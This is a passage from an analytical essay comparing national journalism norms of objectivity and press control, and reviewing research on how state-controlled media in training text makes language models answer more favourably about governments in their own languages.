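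Bandurski was commenting on an article in the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, in which the journalism professor Chen Lidan gave a milder reading of the speech. Chen wrote that positive reporting does not mean leaving out bad news, that restrained criticism can do good, and that stories that flatter a few officials can damage the Party's standing. He also quoted the editor Lu Dingyi's 1943 advice to reporters to consult the people involved in a matter or in charge of it, show them the draft and accept their changes. Chen took this as a lesson in learning from ordinary people, while Bandurski took it as a way of checking facts against Party rule. Both readings are possible when the people involved and the people in charge agree, but Lu's advice doesn't cover cases where they disagree, as they do about the pension law.

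Xi partly answered the question of who checks the government. He told the press to confront social problems, and compared officials who cover them up to people burying their heads in the sand. But he wanted criticism of major policies to go to higher authorities through internal channels rather than the media. Chinese journalists have long written confidential reports of this kind. These reports can alert the central government when a province is cheating its pensioners. They are much less useful when the central government's own policy is at fault, because the public never sees the criticism and only the leaders who made the policy can judge it.

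A journalist who followed the speech would answer the pension question much as the official reply does, giving correct figures and explaining what the law is for. The same journalist might expose a local office that pays pensions late, but would use a confidential report to convey the view that the law is a mistake.

A language model that learned to put constructive news first would open with the achievements of both Beijing's and Berlin's pension laws, while one with only a pro-Chinese stance might defend Beijing's law and criticize Berlin's.

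### Professional ideals in the Chinese press

Chinese journalists were discussing objectivity in the 1930s, and some still treat it as the core of their profession. *Being objective with a personal perspective* (Tong, 2015) draws on interviews, mostly from 2011, with 15 environmental reporters at two large and relatively outspoken newspapers. The reporters believed in quoting several sides and checking each side's claims. But one thought "pure balance" would only confuse readers, and almost all agreed that reporters should arrange the competing views according to their own judgement. Tong connects this view to the Confucian idea that intellectuals should educate the people and watch over their rulers.

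Tong then read 85 of the reporters' articles. The articles mainly blamed pollution on the national drive for growth and on the officials and businesses behind it, even though they cited officials, experts and other elites nearly four times as often as ordinary people. The reporters explained that citing authoritative sources protected them from political trouble. One article about sandstorms quoted three scholars who disagreed with one another, but still arranged their views into a criticism of the government.

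These Chinese reporters used quotations to express their own opinions, whereas Tuchman's American reporters used them to keep their opinions out of the paper, or at least to appear to. A researcher who only counted sources would have mistaken the Chinese articles for the official line, and could make the same mistake with a chatbot's answers. Tong's sample was small and unusually liberal, and the interviews took place before Xi's speech, so they can't show how common such work is now.

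*Chinese-style Pragmatic Objectivity in War Reporting* reports Zhang's 2012 interviews with 16 war correspondents, most of whom saw objectivity as a universal professional duty. Some also gave the practical reason that China was not fighting in the wars they covered. They felt able to report evenly on Israel and the Palestinians at a time when Beijing wanted good relations with both. Reporting evenly was harder in Libya in 2011. One television reporter held up Muammar Gaddafi's Green Book and filmed young Libyans who did not know what was in it, to show how far his influence had declined. Editors at headquarters cut the piece paragraph by paragraph.

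Reporters like those Tong describes would quote the ministry, an economist and a bricklayer on the pension law, and arrange the quotes so that readers could work out who would pay for the law.

### Development journalism

Alan Chalkley coined the term "development journalist" in 1968 while chairing a training course for economics writers in Asia. He said that all journalists should give the facts and interpret them. A development journalist should also "promote" them, which meant making ordinary readers see how serious a country's economic problems were and think about possible solutions. Gunaratne and Hasim report in *Social Responsibility Theory Revisited* that nobody has since produced an agreed definition of the term.

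Several writers defined development journalism as a way of holding governments to account. In 1978 Aggarwala proposed that reporters compare a development project as planned with the project as carried out, and the benefits officials claimed with the effects on people's lives. In 1982 Ogan added that the media doing this should be independent of the government. Johan Galtung and Richard Vincent later recommended never printing growth figures without showing how the gains were distributed, for example how much went to the poorest tenth. The case for this kind of reporting is strong, because news organisations that favour famous people and dramatic events tend to miss slow changes, such as whether a village's new well still works after five years, and those changes matter most to the poor.

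Many governments wanted the press to serve the state's aims. In 1963 Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's president, told a conference of African journalists that a truly African press existed to carry forward "our revolutionary purpose". Kenneth Kaunda of Zambia developed a philosophy he called humanism, which put the media in the custody of the state. Leaders like these had a case, because they had inherited privately owned media from the colonial period and wanted to unite new nations and teach adults to read. Some governments put radios and televisions in schools and community centres instead of private homes. Banda, in *An Appraisal of the Applicability of Development Journalism*, argues that development journalism was a useful idea, but that state interference then damaged its reputation.

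Western critics called the result "government-say-so journalism". Gunaratne and Hasim reply that this confuses reporting about development with reporting controlled by the government. Aggarwala's test supports them, since a journalist who applies it will often embarrass officials. But a government can easily take over the idea. In 2008, Ethiopia drafted a policy that made development journalism the official style of its state media. Skjerdal interviewed 61 journalists at Ethiopian state outlets for *Justifying Self-censorship*, and they described extensive self-censorship, which most disapproved of but practiced anyway. Reporters are unlikely to compare official claims with results if the officials employ them. Galtung and Vincent suggested that a reporter in such places could set a government statement beside the reality without spelling out the connection, much as Tong's reporters did with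 their scholars.

An independent development journalist covering pensions would look up what earlier reforms had promised and what they saved. The journalist would also report on builders who physically can't work two more years, and on ways to spare them from having to. A journalist in Nkrumah's tradition would explain to the same builders why the country needed their sacrifice.

### Social harmony in Singapore and elsewhere

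Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's prime minister from 1959 to 1990, based his case on the danger of violence. In *Address by Prime Minister Mr Lee Kuan Yew* (Lee, 1988), he told American newspaper editors that their model suited the United States but that nobody had proved it suited everyone. Singapore had newspapers in four languages, and their readers shared one small island but had never been a single community. In 1950, a court case over a Dutch girl raised by a Malay Muslim woman set off riots in which more than a dozen people died. Lee blamed the newspaper coverage, first as a human-interest story in English and then in the Malay press. He also pointed to India and Sri Lanka, where in his view competing media had stirred up quarrels over race, language and culture instead of helping people agree.

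Lee offered the BBC World Service as a model for Singapore's press. He described it as reporting events impartially and then interpreting them from a definite point of view, that of Western liberalism. In his view, Singapore's press could also report events impartially, but interpret them from a Singaporean point of view.

Western editors, disturbed by Singapore's recent actions against newspapers, had already questioned Lee about this in Helsinki. According to the *Transcript of the Question-and-Answer Session* (Lee, 1971), Harold Evans of London's Sunday Times agreed that the press should avoid inflaming racial divisions but thought that newspapers should police themselves. He asked why the government also managed ordinary news. Singapore was holding a manager and three journalists from the Chinese-language Nanyang Siang Pau without trial, and another editor asked whether they would ever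 go to court. Lee answered that the paper had been stirring up feeling over Chinese language and culture. He said that preventing riots came first and called the legal questions "niceties" to sort out later.

Lee's argument that press restrictions prevented riots was weaker for the Singapore Herald, an English-language daily that had lost its official news, government advertising and finally its licence. He told the editors that the Herald's readers were not likely to "explode". He instead justified the action against the paper by saying that foreign money was behind it and was undermining Singaporeans' will to defend their country. A government that can restrict the press to keep the peace can also use that power for other purposes.

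Lee argued that elections check the government, and he had won three. But voters can punish only the failures they hear about, and a government that decides what newspapers may report has some control over which failures those are. Later leaders accepted part of this objection. Goh Chok Tong, Lee's successor, said in 2005 that he did not favour "a subservient press", though he wanted editors to understand the national interest (Newswatch, *Singapore leader defends lack of press freedom*, 2005).

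According to the media-assistance organisation CIMA (2022), Ethiopia's dominant broadcasters, all under state or ruling-party control, long stressed national unity and played down ethnic conflict while ethnic polarisation was growing. Nationalist groups on social media, which the government found hard to censor, then helped fuel mass protests. Playing down the conflict had not calmed tensions, and it had left the subject to the groups most willing to exploit it. Someone who shares Lee's view could still cite those groups as proof that uncontrolled media inflame people.

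A Singaporean paper in Lee's tradition would report the pension figures and the main objections soberly and print the ministry's answer in full. It would be very careful with any suggestion that one ethnic group was paying for another's retirement, even if the figures supported it.

### Contextual objectivity

Mohammed El-Nawawy and Adel Iskandar coined the term "contextual objectivity" when writing about Al Jazeera, the Arabic news channel founded in Qatar in 1996. In *The Minotaur of 'Contextual Objectivity'* (El-Nawawy and Iskandar, 2002), they describe it as covering all sides of a story while reflecting the values, beliefs and sentiments of the audience. They compare this kind of reporting to the Minotaur, half man and half bull, because reporters must satisfy both reason and their viewers' instincts.

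During the war in Afghanistan in 2001, Al Jazeera showed civilians whom American strikes had killed or maimed, using footage from Taliban territory that no other channel could get. It also broadcast an American official who argued against Osama bin Laden in fluent Arabic, and its regular interviews with Israeli officials shocked many viewers. The best case for contextual objectivity is that people in different places reasonably want to know different things first. A viewer in Cairo might first ask what the bombs had done to Afghan families, a viewer in New York might first ask whether al-Qaeda could strike again, and reporters could answer both truthfully.

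The Economist called the concept "at best a muddle, at worst, an evasion". El-Nawawy and Iskandar reply that practically every broadcaster works this way, including CNN. If so, the term is more useful for describing news than for judging it, because it also fits a channel that simply panders to its viewers. They could have answered the objection by distinguishing a broadcaster's choice of questions from its answers. An audience's situation is a good reason to choose one question over another, but it can't change how many civilians died. They also take accusations of both pro-American and anti-American bias as a sign that Al Jazeera "must be doing something right", but inaccurate reporting can also draw complaints from both sides.

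Al Jazeera held many Arab governments to account and ignored their limits on what could be reported. But the Qatari government funded the channel, and in October 2001 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, reportedly asked the Qatari emir to "rein in" its coverage, evidently believing that the emir had the power to do so.

If the pension law were French, an Arab channel would quote the ministry and the unions, as other outlets would. It might then turn first to the law's effect on Moroccans and Algerians who had worked in France for part of their lives. A chatbot could do something similar, but it would need information about the user, since a question in Arabic might come from Rabat or from a suburb of Paris.

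### The same restraint in democracies

American news organisations also accepted some official guidance after the attacks of September 2001. El-Nawawy and Iskandar recount that Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, urged television executives to stop showing bin Laden's statements live or unedited, in case they contained coded messages. Many networks agreed, and one executive called the decision "patriotic". Tim Russert, a prominent political interviewer, said he was a journalist but an American first. Western theories of the press include this kind of cooperation. *In their own words* (Standaert, Hanitzsch and Dedonder, 2019) lists among the commonly accepted roles of journalists a "collaborative" one, in which they support the authorities, particularly in national emergencies.

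Chinese reporters have also faced American restrictions. One who accompanied US troops in Afghanistan in 2010 told Zhang that press officers discouraged certain stories by warning that the soldiers he lived with could be demoted. American editors, however, could publicly refuse such restrictions. The New York Times argued in November 2001 that openness should not be a casualty of war. Xi's rules apply in peacetime too, and Chinese editors have no comparable freedom to reject them.

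Some American editors have also taken up the aims of development journalism. From around 1989, the "public journalism" movement encouraged newspapers to start from citizens' concerns and help citizens look for solutions. Gunaratne and Hasim consider this almost the same idea as development journalism.

India has tried to limit communal violence largely in the way Evans recommended. The Press Council of India's guidelines ask newspapers to verify reports of religious clashes, write about them with restraint, and avoid breaking down the victims by community. The council can censure a paper but can't close it. But leaving out the victims' religion can also hide that a mob attacked only one group.

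A language model faces the same choice when a user asks which community started a riot. The usual reason for restraint is weaker for a model than for a newspaper, because each answer goes to one person rather than to a whole town on the same morning. But thousands of people may ask the same question within hours, while the facts are still unclear, and a wrong answer could spread as fast as any rumour. If the model refuses to answer, some users will turn to the kind of social media groups that filled the gap in Ethiopia.

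## How far journalists in different countries disagree about objectivity

Laws, codes and leaders' speeches describe what journalists are supposed to do, but reporters may believe something quite different, so researchers have surveyed them directly, now in about 75 countries. Most journalists share some basic beliefs about facts, for instance that they should tell the audience when a source is lying. They disagree much more about their duties towards the government, and they use words like "objective" and "detached" for different kinds of conduct.

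### Five definitions in four democracies

Donsbach and Klett (1993), in *Subjective objectivity*, compared journalists who made daily decisions about political news in the United States, Britain, West Germany and Italy. Donsbach's *Cómo entender al periodismo* (2014) reprints the study in Spanish. Between 216 and 338 journalists in each country filled in the same questionnaire. They said how far they agreed with five descriptions of good reporting, and then picked the one closest to their own understanding of "objectivity". The table gives the percentage who picked each:

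| Objectivity means | US | Britain | Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing each side's position fairly | 40 | 31 | 21 | 28 |
| Going beyond the sides' statements to the hard facts | 28 | 28 | 42 | 30 |
| Keeping the journalist's political beliefs out | 22 | 17 | 17 | 29 |
| Questioning each side equally thoroughly | 9 | 22 | 19 | 10 |
| Making clear which side has the better case | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

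No definition had majority support in any country. American journalists most often chose the one that fits the two-sided reply to the pension question, while German journalists most often chose the one that fits the reply based on the budget projections. Donsbach and Klett concluded that the English-speaking and continental journalists had partly different professional cultures.

Part of the difference is only about what the word "objectivity" means. When the journalists rated the five descriptions as marks of good reporting, 78 per cent of the Americans and 74 per cent of the Germans gave getting at the hard facts the strongest possible agreement. So the Americans wanted hard facts too, but many of them used the word "objectivity" only for fairness between the sides.

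Half of the left-leaning German journalists chose the hard-facts definition of objectivity, compared with a quarter of the right-leaning ones. Political leaning made little difference among American and British journalists. In all four countries, the definition was more popular among journalists who were less committed to an impartial press. Donsbach and Klett inferred that the search for hard facts usually goes together with defending a point of view. They may be right, but the questionnaire described an impartial press as one that gives a balanced account of all significant views. A reporter who thinks the evidence often favours one side would have doubts about that kind of press without wanting to campaign for any side.

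### Beliefs that most journalists share

The Worlds of Journalism Study, a research network based in Munich, has extended such comparisons far beyond the West. In its pilot, researchers interviewed 100 journalists in each country between 2007 and 2009. *Mapping Journalism Cultures Across Nations* (Hanitzsch, Hanusch and colleagues, 2011) covers 18 of the countries and reports how much of the variation in the answers came from differences between countries. These differences accounted for less than 4 per cent of the variation on the statement that journalists keep their own beliefs out of their reporting, so two journalists in Cairo were likely to disagree about it almost as much as one in Cairo and one in Vienna. Differences between countries accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation on strict impartiality, but 26 per cent on supporting official policies and 32 per cent on providing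 analysis.

Journalists who agree that they should be impartial may still mean different things by it. The Worlds of Journalism Study's *Journalism cultures* (2011) gives pilot results for 21 countries. Of these, Egyptian journalists agreed most strongly both that they were "strictly impartial" (an average of 4.65 out of 5) and that they always made clear which side in a dispute had the better position (3.73). American journalists scored 4.02 on the first statement but only 1.98 on the second. Hanitzsch and colleagues found that journalists in several other countries, most of them developing ones, combined the two views as the Egyptians did, and remarked that this might seem counter-intuitive to Western journalists. The two views are compatible, since a judge has to be impartial and also has to reach a verdict. On this understanding, a journalist could tell readers that the government is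 right about pensions and still be impartial, provided that the protesters had a fair hearing first.

For the study's much larger third wave, published as *Journalism Under Duress* (Hanitzsch, Hanusch and colleagues, 2025), national teams surveyed 32,354 journalists in 75 countries, mostly between 2021 and 2025. According to *WJS3 Methodology* (Lauerer and Grünewald), the teams were to sample news organisations randomly or systematically, and then journalists within them. Participants needed some editorial responsibility, and had to earn at least half their income from journalism or spend at least half their working time on it. About two-thirds of the surveys took place online.

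Arroyave, Vos and colleagues, in *Journalistic Epistemologies*, report how strongly these journalists agreed with statements about truth and knowledge, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They agreed most with "Journalists should alert audiences when a source's claim is untruthful", which averaged about 4.1. The average was 4.39 in the United States, 4.40 in Germany and 4.12 in the United Arab Emirates, and was below the midpoint of 3 only in Kosovo and Uzbekistan. By this standard, the two-sided pension reply falls short if its author knows that one of the forecasts is false.

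But national teams could leave that question out, and China and Britain have no published score. The nearest substitute is a question about how important it is to counteract disinformation, which Chinese journalists rated at 4.50 and Americans at 4.24. It is a weak substitute because journalists first have to decide what counts as disinformation. A journalist who believes the ministry's figures might treat the protesters' forecast as the disinformation to counteract.

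American and Chinese journalists also gave almost the same answer when asked whether "it is possible to represent objective reality in reporting" (3.82 and 3.87). This is compatible with Xi's dispute with liberal journalists, which is mainly about who decides what the whole picture looks like.

Ukraine scored only 2.15 on the same statement, by far the lowest result, and Ukrainian journalists agreed unusually strongly that those in power inevitably shape the truth (4.03, against an average of 2.77). These figures are a poor basis for any theory about war and objectivity, although a war full of propaganda could well have made journalists doubt that they can show reality as it is. Only 185 Ukrainians took part, 5 per cent of those invited, and Lauerer and Grünewald list the country among nine whose samples were too small. On all five statements that every team had to include, the Ukrainian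 scores also look almost like the reverse of a neighbouring country's, while those on the optional statements look ordinary. A reversed scale in the data could produce that pattern.

### Scrutinising the government or supporting it

The same journalists rated the importance of 24 tasks in their daily work, from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important). Hanitzsch, Hamada and colleagues, in *Perceptions of Journalistic Roles*, give the results, and on tasks that involve the government the countries are far apart:

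| Country | Be a detached observer | Monitor those in power | Support government policy | Support national development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.80 | 4.05 | 1.44 | 1.94 |
| Britain | 3.93 | 3.78 | 1.34 | 2.32 |
| Germany | 4.16 | 3.52 | 1.39 | 2.16 |
| Philippines | 3.48 | 4.35 | 3.01 | 4.08 |
| Singapore | 3.76 | 3.38 | 2.40 | 2.99 |
| China | 3.43 | 2.93 | 4.40 | 4.41 |
| UAE | 4.67 | 2.32 | 4.35 | 3.29 |

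Raw averages like these can mislead because people in some countries tend to rate everything highly. Hanitzsch, Hamada and colleagues therefore also combined some of the tasks into four roles and centred the scores by subtracting a country's average across all four roles from its score on each. The collaborative role, for example, consists of supporting government policy and conveying a positive image of political leaders. Chinese journalists rated these two tasks at about 4.4 on average and the four roles together at about 3.6, giving a centred score of 0.76. For American journalists, the figures were about 1.3 and 2.4, giving a centred score of -1.09. Only China and the UAE had centred collaborative scores above zero. A centred score shows how a role ranks among a country's own priorities, so it can't show that journalists in one country care more about politics overall than those in another.

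China's collaborative score was only 0.07 in the study's second wave (2012–2016). Xi gave his speech on the Party principle in 2016. Chinese journalists may have come to agree with him, the more critical ones may have left the profession, or those who stayed may have become more careful about what they tell researchers. The survey can't show which explanation is right. Whatever the cause, the gap between Chinese and American journalists has not been closing.

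The figures also support those who distinguish development journalism from loyalty to the government. Journalists in China and the Philippines both rated support for national development above 4. But Filipino journalists considered monitoring the powerful more important than American journalists did, as Aggarwala would have wished, while Chinese journalists ranked it near the bottom.

Singapore's journalists seem lukewarm about the role that Lee Kuan Yew gave them, which suggests that a country's official doctrine can be a poor guide to what its journalists believe. They rated supporting national development at 2.99 and supporting government policy at 2.40, far below the Chinese figures. Their centred score for the collaborative role fell from -0.01 in the second wave to -0.59 in the third. Only 184 took part, too few by the study's standard, so the size of the change is uncertain.

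### Detached observers in the Emirates

Journalists in the UAE rated being a detached observer at 4.67, well above the American 3.80, but gave monitoring those in power the lowest score of any country in the survey. Western accounts usually link the two roles, on the view that a reporter who stands back from politics is in a good position to scrutinise politicians.

Their other answers suggest what they meant by detachment. They gave the lowest scores of any country to providing analysis (2.59), letting people express their views (2.86) and shining a light on society's problems (2.64). They gave 4.35 to both supporting government policy and conveying a positive image of leaders. A journalist with these priorities can be detached by adding nothing personal to the story. On the pension law, such a reporter would pass on the finance ministry's statement accurately and without comment, much like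 the official reply. An American reporter would probably call that stenography and think of detachment mainly as distance from the ministry.

Portuguese journalists gave the highest scores in the survey both to being a detached observer (4.88) and to monitoring those in power (4.71). Emirati journalists rated detachment similarly but were at the opposite end of the scale on monitoring. We therefore can't tell from journalists' support for detachment whether they would challenge the government's figures.

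However, the Emirati score for detachment has not been stable. In the second wave it was only 3.45, below the American 4.09, according to the Worlds of Journalism Study's *Aggregated Data on Key Variables*. The share of UAE journalists who called detachment very or extremely important rose from 49 per cent to the 94 per cent given in the Worlds of Journalism Study's *United Arab Emirates*. Such a large rise may partly reflect which journalists were surveyed or how they understood the question, so the exact figure of 4.67 is not very reliable. The low priority of scrutiny and the high priority of collaboration are more reliable, since both also appeared in the second wave.

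### How far to trust the answers

Only 8 per cent of the journalists whom researchers approached in the United States took part, and 7 per cent in Britain. The people who answer such surveys may care more about professional ideals than those who ignore them, and a large sample doesn't correct for that. Response rates were far higher in China (71 per cent, on paper) and the UAE (85 per cent, online), which reduces this problem but doesn't ensure candid answers. Zhou and Xue note in *China* that Chinese journalism has historically worked under state oversight. A journalist there who believes in challenging the government has good reason not to write it down, even when a researcher promises anonymity. The gap in beliefs between Chinese and American journalists may therefore be smaller than the gap in their scores.

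Differences in question wording also make comparison difficult. In the pilot, American journalists agreed much more strongly than Germans that they provided analysis in their work (4.14 against 2.74). In the third wave, journalists rated how important it was to provide analysis of current affairs, and the Germans scored higher than the Americans (4.27 against 3.58). The samples had also changed, but a reversal this large makes it risky to call either country's press more analytical based on a single question.

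Translation adds to the problem. Finnish journalists agreed more than Chinese ones that those in power inevitably shape the truth (3.58 against 3.37), while Swedish journalists scored 2.49. Finland and Sweden are unlikely to differ that much in how power works. A journalist can agree with the statement as a complaint, as a plain description or even as something to accept, and a slight change of tone in translation might favour one of these readings. Hanitzsch, Hanusch and colleagues admitted in 2011 that Western thinking might have biased the concepts they asked about. A questionnaire based on Lu Dingyi's advice to reporters might have asked how often they showed their drafts to the people concerned, and many American journalists would have scored low.

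### What journalists say and what they publish

Journalists who answer a survey honestly are still describing an ideal, and the news they produce may differ from it. Psychologists have found that people's values generally match their behaviour, but Hallin and Mancini argued that journalists in different countries differ more in their practice than in their survey answers. If they are right, published news varies more between countries than the broad agreement on impartiality suggests.

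The Journalistic Role Performance project, led by the Chilean researcher Claudia Mellado, looks for signs of different journalistic roles in published news stories. For example, questioning an official's conduct counts towards the watchdog role, and praising a government policy counts towards a loyal role. The researchers can then compare the stories with what journalists at the same outlets say they value. In an early study of Chile's national press, *Between Rhetoric and Practice* (2014), Mellado and Arjen van Dalen found a considerable gap between the two, and the gap for the watchdog role was among the widest. Later comparisons between countries found that newspapers mixed the roles in ways that fitted neither Hallin and Mancini's three models nor the usual regional groupings.

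Reporters may fall short of their ideals because of deadlines, owners, understaffing or fear of punishment, among other reasons. Readers see only what is published, and language models are pretrained on that same text. An Emirati journalist may privately want to question the finance minister, but a model trained on the newspaper gets only the minister's statement.

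## What models take from their training text

Pretraining text gives a language model its first examples of finance ministers, protesters and the word "reform", and it vastly outweighs the text the developer adds later. A model trained on newspapers that leave official statements unchallenged will probably leave them unchallenged too, unless later training changes this. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, May 2026) reports six linked studies that tested a version of this idea. The studies make a good case that a government's control of its press influences the answers of American models. But they measured which answers favour a government, so their evidence on neutrality norms is mostly indirect.

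### Why answers lean on text in the same language

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a question in Chinese consists almost entirely of tokens that rarely occur in English text. During pretraining those tokens mostly appeared beside other Chinese tokens, so the model learned to continue them the way Chinese writers tend to. Its answer to a question about the pension law therefore draws more on newspapers in the language of the question, whether Chinese or English.

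The separation between languages is incomplete, because a model uses many of the same parameters for every language. Earlier research cited by Waight and colleagues suggests that models trained mainly on English use it as an intermediate step when processing other languages. Both facts and slants learned from English text can turn up in a Vietnamese answer.

English has the largest share of the web, though estimates of its lead differ widely. According to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), 49.5 per cent of websites used English in August 2026, and Spanish came next with 6.0 per cent. OBDILCI, a group that studies languages online, counts pages instead of sites and puts English at about 20 per cent and Chinese at 19. On the most visited sites, however, it finds less than 3 per cent of pages in Chinese. Common Crawl, whose copies of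 the web are used in many training sets, has acknowledged that English is overrepresented in its collection, and in December 2024 it started inviting speakers of other languages to help correct this. This imbalance alone probably gives American and British habits of reporting an advantage in most models.

In a language with less text, one large publisher can also make up more of what a model learns. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that is scarce in the training text and little spoken outside the institution's country. Governments that control their national press often meet most of these conditions.

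### Scripted news in the training text

China's Publicity Department sends articles for newspapers to print. Waight and colleagues combined 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought through approved news. They searched for this state-coordinated media in CulturaX, a public training set that contains nearly 190 million Chinese documents. They counted two documents as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences (a similarity of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1). Two research assistants checked samples of the matches. Even for pairs just above the threshold, they judged that in at least 85.6 per cent, one document copied the other or both copied a common source.

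More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese part of CulturaX. The share ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 per cent among documents that named particular leaders or political institutions, but was close to the overall rate among documents about football or the weather. The higher figures matter more here because a model's answers about Xi Jinping draw mainly on text about him.

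Only about 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. Most were pages that shared passages with official articles rather than full reprints, often because standard official phrases had spread across the Chinese internet. A developer who removed every government site from the training text would therefore leave most of this material in.

Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports that state-produced news is 41 times more common than Chinese-language Wikipedia in a typical training set. That comparison counts only pages at Wikipedia's own address and misses copies elsewhere. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text the same way they searched for official text, the ratio was about 12, which is the fairer figure.

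OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training text secret, so Waight and colleagues looked for signs of it in what the models could recite. They took 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and gave five commercial models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the ordinary Chinese web. Easier guessing doesn't explain this result, since the openings of the official phrases had more possible endings in ordinary text. A model can recite only a small part of what it has learned, so even a rate of 3 per cent suggests much more official text went into training.

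*Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, reports higher rates for newer and larger models in a test that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers told the 2026 models to continue the text without comment. The older models had not received this instruction in the same form, so the difference in instructions may explain some of the increase.

### An experiment with extra pretraining

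Official text could be present in a training set without changing any answers. To test its effect, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news, a second on other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length, and a third on ordinary Chinese web text, excluding documents that resembled state-coordinated media. Each copy received up to 64,000 documents and then the same mostly English examples of how to answer questions. The researchers used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers with those of a Llama 2 that had received only the examples.

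After training on just 6,400 scripted articles, the first copy gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80 per cent of the time when asked about China in Chinese. The effect also appeared in other languages, and tended to be larger in those that share more tokens with simplified Chinese. It was largest in traditional Chinese, then Japanese, then Korean. Answers in English also shifted, but less. The experiment gave similar results with the newer Llama 3.1.

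The experiment probably exaggerates the size of the effect in commercial models. The copies were trained on the Chinese documents last, and recent training text tends to influence a model more than older text. The effect weakened when the researchers translated the question-and-answer examples into Chinese. Companies use far more such examples than the 6,706 in this experiment, so their post-training may also weaken the influence of official text, at least in languages it covers well.

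The third copy had seen no recognisable state-coordinated text, yet its answers about China also became more favourable. Another possible explanation is that people write more warmly about their own country, so answers in Chinese would favour China even without propaganda. Scripted news did have a larger effect than the matched news from state-controlled papers, which suggests that the government's own wording adds to the effect. But ordinary Chinese web text is a poor guide to what people would write if they were free to, because censors have removed much of the criticism. The experiment can separate the effect of scripted news from that of other Chinese web text, but it can't show whether the other text favours China because people feel warmly about their country or because critical writing was censored.

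### The same question in Chinese and English

Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model on a different mix of text, so Waight and colleagues asked commercial models the same questions in two languages. In a preregistered experiment, nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question, one asked in Chinese and the other in English. The answers were translated into one language so that the assistants could not tell which was which. They judged the answer from the Chinese question more favourable to China in 75.3 per cent of cases. For questions on other subjects the figure was 52.8 per cent, close to chance.

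In a larger test that used language models as judges, four models showed the same tendency. The answer to the Chinese question was more favourable to China 68.8 per cent of the time for Claude Sonnet, 88.2 per cent for the larger Claude Opus, 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o. Each company's models judged that company's own answers, which is a weakness, but correcting the results with human ratings hardly changed them.

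The researchers had written those questions themselves, so they repeated the test with 822 real messages to ChatGPT and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all of which mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. The Chinese versions again got more favourable answers. In a sample of 98 ChatGPT conversations about Chinese politics, 46 of the Chinese-speaking users wanted a text written for them, often for school or work, and only 29 wanted information or an opinion. A student writing a school essay on "Chinese-style modernisation" may well want the official account, but a user who asks how the economy is doing probably doesn't.

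*Model Audit*, on the project's website, still finds the gap in every commercial model tested in 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. This time a panel of six models judged the answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro shows only a small gap because its English answers also strongly favour China. The new analysis leaves out questions that a model refused in either language, which for Gemini was almost a quarter of them. This makes favourability easier to compare but discards evidence about neutrality, since declining to answer is itself a neutrality norm. Some models explained their refusals to discuss non-Chinese leaders by citing a policy of non-interference, which is a different reason from not taking sides.

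These percentages show that a user who changes languages gets a different account of the same government, usually without knowing it. They don't show which account is fairer. A judge who finds the Chinese answer more favourable may be comparing it with an English answer that is too harsh, since English-language reporting on China has its own habits and omissions. Xi's complaint about Western media would apply to a model trained on that reporting.

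### Press freedom in 37 countries

If affection for one's own country explained the gap, a model should also describe Denmark more warmly in Danish than in English. Waight and colleagues tested this in 37 countries, choosing languages with at least 70 per cent of their speakers in one country so that each national press would strongly influence the text in its language. For the full test, they put 6,051 prompts about countries, institutions and leaders to four models in English and the national language. They compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

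The less free a country's press, the more often the models answered more favourably in its own language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, the Claude models treated the two languages about equally, and the OpenAI models were, if anything, less favourable in the national language. Affection for one's own country is hard to accept as the only explanation, since Danes are probably no less fond of Denmark than Turkmens are of Turkmenistan. Newspapers that compete for readers have more reason to print bad news about the government than a controlled press does. The pattern also held with several other measures of media freedom, and it generally held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language.

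The result is still a correlation across countries that differ in many other ways. The index puts India in its lowest category with Turkmenistan, yet India has a large and argumentative press, so official text can hardly reach a model the same way in both countries. Countries with little press freedom may also have fewer independent websites for reasons unrelated to censorship, such as poverty. *Cross-National Audit* finds the same pattern in 2026 models, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of the older ones, but this doesn't establish its cause.

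Waight and colleagues accept that none of their six studies is decisive on its own. They could identify only part of what the Chinese state writes or influences, and could not compare a commercial model with an otherwise identical one trained without state-controlled media. They argue that the influence of state-controlled media on the models best explains the results of all six studies together, which seems right. They found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence the models, though the results give governments an incentive to try.

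Language matters much less for some other political questions. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) found very small differences in models' opinions across five Western languages, and these did not match the differences in public opinion that surveys found between the countries. *Navigating the digital spectrum* found larger shifts across its 14 languages, often of 0.5 to 0.8 points on a political compass. But a model told to answer as a left-wing libertarian remained closer to that corner of the compass than to the opposite one in every language, which suggests that models represent politics in much the same way across languages, with small shifts in each. These findings are compatible with those of Waight and colleagues, because a model can give similar answers about taxes in every language and still describe a particular government more favorably in that government's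 language, where more of the text about it comes from a press it controls.

### Paywalls and free state media

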